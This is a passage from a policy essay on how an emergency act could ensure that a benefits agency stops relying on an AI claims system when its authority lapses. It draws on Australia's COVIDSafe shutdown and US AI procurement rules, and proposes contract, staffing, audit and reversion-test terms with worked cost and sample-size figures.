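The department cut the connection between users' phones and the data store, so the shutdown didn't depend on people choosing to stop using the app. It also closed the portal that health officials had used and released a version of the app that told people to uninstall it. Google had said it couldn't prevent people from installing copies from outside its store, and the app still looked active to anyone who hadn't updated it, but none of these copies could send data anywhere. Similarly, the invented agency could make its payment software reject the AI system's output from the expiry date, even if somebody left the system running.

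The regulator, with help from the accounting firm PwC, found that the department had fully met the first two duties and partly met the third. The department hadn't told users that collection was no longer possible, apart from a notice in the final version of the app. The law required it to inform users after deleting the data, but it needed that data to contact them directly. It had sent notices to about 3.3 million users before the deletion, but afterward it could only update its websites.

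Deletion also conflicted with Australia's archives law, which forbids officials from destroying government records unless another law requires it. After taking legal advice, the department kept aggregated statistics and deleted the rest. Without the deletion duty in section 94P, it would probably have had to keep the personal data too.

But that duty covered only the national store, not data that state officials had already taken from it. The OAIC separately assessed how state and territory authorities controlled access to the data. Its *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* lists 20 recommendations on risks such as missing privacy assessments. An emergency AI act would similarly have to cover the housing office that had copied the benefits agency's approval codes.

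The law also set no end date. OAIC's *Privacy obligations regarding COVIDSafe and COVID app data* explains that the data period ended only once the minister was satisfied that the app was no longer required or likely to be effective. From 16 November 2021 to 15 May 2022, no user who tested positive uploaded any records. The minister's determination came in July, after a change of government. Brookes's *Controversial COVIDSafe app is finally scrapped* reports that the new minister, Mark Butler, called the app a "colossal waste" of taxpayers' money. The app's authority therefore ended by ministerial decision, not by expiry, and the minister had little reason to protect his predecessors' failed project.

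### Whether the law or disuse ended the app

The information commissioner, Angelene Falk, said the law's privacy protections had been effective. Her office's review supports her on deletion, but the law probably isn't why the app ended. The app had cost A$21 million, according to Information Age's *Government kills failed 21m COVIDSafe app*, and Brookes reports that it had identified only 17 unique close contacts. Officials could switch it off without hiring anyone.

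In 2020 the British government rejected calls for a dedicated law on the NHS COVID-19 app, which served England and Wales. It shut the app without one on 27 April 2023, when few people still used it. The app kept records of encounters on people's phones, so there was no central store to delete.

Singapore is a harder test because its app, TraceTogether, had reached more than 90% of residents. For a time, people had to use the app or an electronic token to enter many buildings. The government disclosed in January 2021 that police could obtain the data, and Parliament then restricted police use to serious crimes. In February 2023 the government shut the system down and deleted the data, except for records from a murder case. A heavily used system can evidently be shut down, although Singapore had already dropped most of the entry checks in 2022.

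All three governments also stopped trying to trace every contact, so no official had to do by hand what an app had done. But the invented agency still receives 10,000 claims a week. COVIDSafe therefore supports only part of the defender's reply. A statute can make an agency switch off servers and delete data, but restoring the work of 120 officers requires other terms.

### Terms for contracts and data

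The most direct way to reduce an agency's commitment to a vendor is to have the contract end when the authority does, with no termination fee. Suppose a vendor asks £10 million a year for a three-year contract, or £11 million a year for one that ends if the authority lapses. If the authority lapses after eighteen months, the second contract will have cost £1.5 million more, but under the first the agency would still owe £15 million for a system that may no longer decide claims. The agency could technically comply with the expiry term by signing a new contract with the same vendor and calling it "decision support". To prevent this, the act would have to cover any software that does the same job.

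A spending cut-off bars the agency from paying to run the system after the expiry date, including by extending the contract. Auditors can check compliance in the accounts. The cut-off needs an exception for storing the records that appeals require, since a complete ban would stop those payments too. An agency could evade the cut-off by paying for three years in advance. A vendor could also run the system for free, much as Palantir charged the NHS £1 in 2020, so the act would have to prohibit free use too.

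To depend less on its data systems, the agency needs its records in a format that officers can use. American purchasing rules partly address this need. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22, instructs federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in. Possible contract terms include knowledge transfer from the vendor, portable data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and transparent pricing. The memo has applied to new solicitations since about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. It does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

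M-25-22 appears to remain in force. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), a policy database entry, mentions no replacement, and on 28 October Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) cited M-25-22 as federal policy. A General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, also took effect on 19 October 2026. It requires vendors to let agencies export their data in open or standard machine-readable formats and move it to another service. When the contract ends, vendors must delete the data and any custom versions of the model, and document the deletion.

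The vendor would need engineering time to meet these terms and would presumably charge for it. The terms also help mainly with changing vendors. A complete export could let a rival load every score into its own system and still not give an officer the employer's letter explaining why a claimant lost their job. To discourage the vendor from complying in name only, the agency could withhold the final payment until its officers had decided fifty claims using only the exported files.

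GSA's clause has other gaps that would matter in an emergency. It covers only language models, so it would not cover a system that scores claims by another method. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), vendors keep their pre-existing configurations and workflows, even those they improve during the contract. If the agency's checks for seasonal workers began as a vendor's template, the agency and the vendor could dispute who owns them.

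FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can suspend use of a model at any time, and that GSA capped a vendor's liability for decommissioning at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. A lapse isn't the vendor's fault, so an agency should expect to pay for decommissioning itself unless it negotiates better terms.

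Vought's guidance may also start the handover too late. It tells agencies to arrange access to their data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract, but that decision may come in the last week if everyone is waiting to see whether Parliament will renew an emergency authority. An emergency act should start the handover on a fixed date, perhaps six months before expiry. The guidance also asks agencies to set criteria for retiring an AI system, but only "where practicable", and an agency in a crisis can easily argue that setting them is impracticable.

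Deletion can also come too early, because officers still need the records behind a refusal if the claimant appeals after the expiry date. Under GSA's clause, a contracting officer can order an exception in writing. An emergency act could require the agency to keep a copy for use only in appeals.

Putting all of these terms in the emergency act would be safer than relying on purchasing rules. M-25-22 replaced a memo from the previous administration, and GSA can rescind its clause. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that a later memo on AI purchases expires after two years.

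### Terms for staff and procedures

Keeping the manual procedure lawful means that officers may always decide a claim by the old method, and that Parliament exempts those decisions from any new deadline that only software can meet. The agency then has to maintain two sets of instructions. It could formally comply by keeping a folder of manual instructions that nobody had opened since the first month, so the act should also require officers to use the procedure.

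For example, the agency could pick 500 claims at random each week for officers to decide without the system. If each officer decided 50 claims a week, this would take ten officers and, at £50,000 a year each, cost £500,000 a year. At the height of the crisis, officers would decide only one claim in 200 this way. In return, the agency would keep its instructions current and have ten people able to teach recruits.

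A funded rehiring plan can address the staff shortage. If 120 recruits start their eight weeks of training before the expiry date instead of on it, the agency avoids the 48,000-claim backlog. Their wages for those eight weeks would be about £920,000, or £19 per claim kept out of the backlog, excluding the trainers' time. Much of that money may be wasted if Parliament renews the authority. An agency could also comply without adding staff who can decide claims, by advertising posts at a wage nobody would accept or by moving the recruits to other work. The act should therefore measure compliance by the number of officers who have recently decided claims unaided, rather than the number of posts.

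In a staged wind-down, officers take back the work gradually while the system can still handle the rest. They might decide a quarter of claims in month sixteen, half in month seventeen and all of them by the end of month eighteen. That requires 50 officers, then 100, then 200. The agency has 80, so it could begin the first stage immediately. It would also discover missing records or outdated instructions while the system was still running. Some claimants would wait longer, and the agency would have to run two methods at once. Managers could meet the early targets by giving officers the easiest claims, so the agency should assign claims at random. Each stage also needs a fixed date, or the wind-down can become another way to extend the authority.

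Outside certification that use has stopped doesn't loosen any of the four holds by itself, but it makes unlawful use more likely to be discovered. The Australian regulator could rely on clear evidence, such as the date of the last registration. A benefits agency is harder to inspect, because officers could paste claims into a different chatbot after the official system was off. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's clause requires an audit trail for systems that work through intermediate steps, and such logs would help. An auditor should also select recent refusals at random and check which documents the responsible officer had opened. This takes auditors' time and gives them access to sensitive files, but a certificate that covers only the official system could miss most of what the law was meant to stop.

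### A test of reversion

Before the authority expires, the agency could test whether its officers can do the work without the system. In month twelve, say, it would switch off the system at one office for two weeks and compare the officers' speed and errors with records from before the crisis. An auditor should choose the office by lot, because managers would be tempted to pick the best one. Other offices shouldn't help with its decisions, though they could take the claims it has no time for.

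Suppose the office has 16 officers, each of whom would once have decided 50 claims a week. If each now manages 40, the agency will need 250 officers after expiry instead of 200, so it must hire 170 people instead of 120. The agency would be much better off learning this in month twelve than the day after expiry.

Reviewers could compare error rates by deciding a sample of claims again from the original evidence, without knowing which period each file comes from. If officers used to get 5% of claims wrong, the reviewers would need roughly 430 files from each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 10%. The office would decide about 1,280 claims in the two weeks, enough for this sample. If the agency no longer has the evidence from before the crisis, it can't make this comparison, but it will have found a problem with its records.

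The test is limited because staff can work unusually hard for two weeks, and a short trial can't show what happens as a backlog grows. A poor result might also reflect only a difficult first few days, so the agency should report the second week separately.

Where the system remains available as an aid, switching it off wouldn't reveal whether officers normally think for themselves. To detect nominal reversion, the agency can have officers record a decision and a reason before they see the system's output, then let them change it. If it samples claims at random, about 385 are enough to estimate the share of changed decisions to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number comes from the usual formula for estimating a share p with a margin of error e:

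n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

The required sample is largest when p = 0.5. With e = 0.05, the formula then gives 384.2, which rounds up to 385 claims. If a few officers decide most of the sampled claims, the agency needs a larger sample, because one officer's habits affect many of the results.

The share of all decisions that officers change can understate how often they defer to the system when they disagree with it. Suppose officers initially disagree with the system on 60 of the 385 claims and switch to its answer on 54. They have changed 14% of their decisions but deferred in 90% of the disagreements. With 60 disagreements, the margin of error on the 90% figure is about eight percentage points. To estimate that figure to within five points whatever its value, the agency would need 385 disagreements, or about 2,500 claims at the same rate of disagreement.

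Changing a decision isn't necessarily a mistake, since the system may have flagged a payslip that the officer overlooked. Reviewers should check whether the changes improved the decisions. The agency could also test whether officers correct the system by giving them closed claims with deliberately wrong outputs, which wouldn't put anyone's benefit at risk.

Recording a decision first may make officers more careful than usual. The agency can measure what happens in ordinary work by randomly assigning some claims to the decide-first method and showing officers the output immediately on the others. If officers' first decisions match the output on 84% of the decide-first claims, and their final decisions match it on 98% of the others, the 14-point difference estimates how much seeing the output affects their decisions. Across an office, this comparison can help distinguish sound agreement from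 rubber-stamping.

### Who would pay for the exit

An agency in a crisis is unlikely to fund preparations to stop using the system it is relying on. An officer who is updating the old manual cannot answer claimants' calls, and the benefit of the update comes later, perhaps under another manager. Managers who expect a renewal have even less reason to train recruits in the old procedures.

The best reply is that Parliament, not the agency, should decide. It can set aside the money in the act that grants the authority and have the finance ministry release it on fixed dates, for exit work only. On the figures above, the shorter contract, ten officers working without the system for eighteen months, and eight weeks of recruits' wages together cost about £3.2 million, compared with £15 million for the vendor's ordinary fees over the same period. Rebuilding data systems and paying auditors would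 add to the cost of exit, perhaps a great deal, but Parliament would at least know part of that cost before it approved the system. Parliament also has the most influence then, because the government needs its votes.

COVIDSafe gives this reply some support, since Parliament passed the exit duties only 18 days after the app's launch. But deletion costs far less than rehiring, and the government needed people to trust the app because using it was voluntary. Claimants can't refuse to let a benefits agency use its AI system, so legislators would face less pressure to add safeguards. Drafting the terms in ordinary times would help. The Cato Institute wants legislatures to settle the limits of emergency powers before anyone is tempted to abuse them.

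An exit fund can't stop a later Parliament from diverting the money or making the authority permanent. Johnson notes that France's Parliament made several emergency powers permanent in 2017, just before its state of emergency expired. But if the agency finds recruits, the fund would let legislators allow the authority to lapse without leaving thousands of claimants unpaid.
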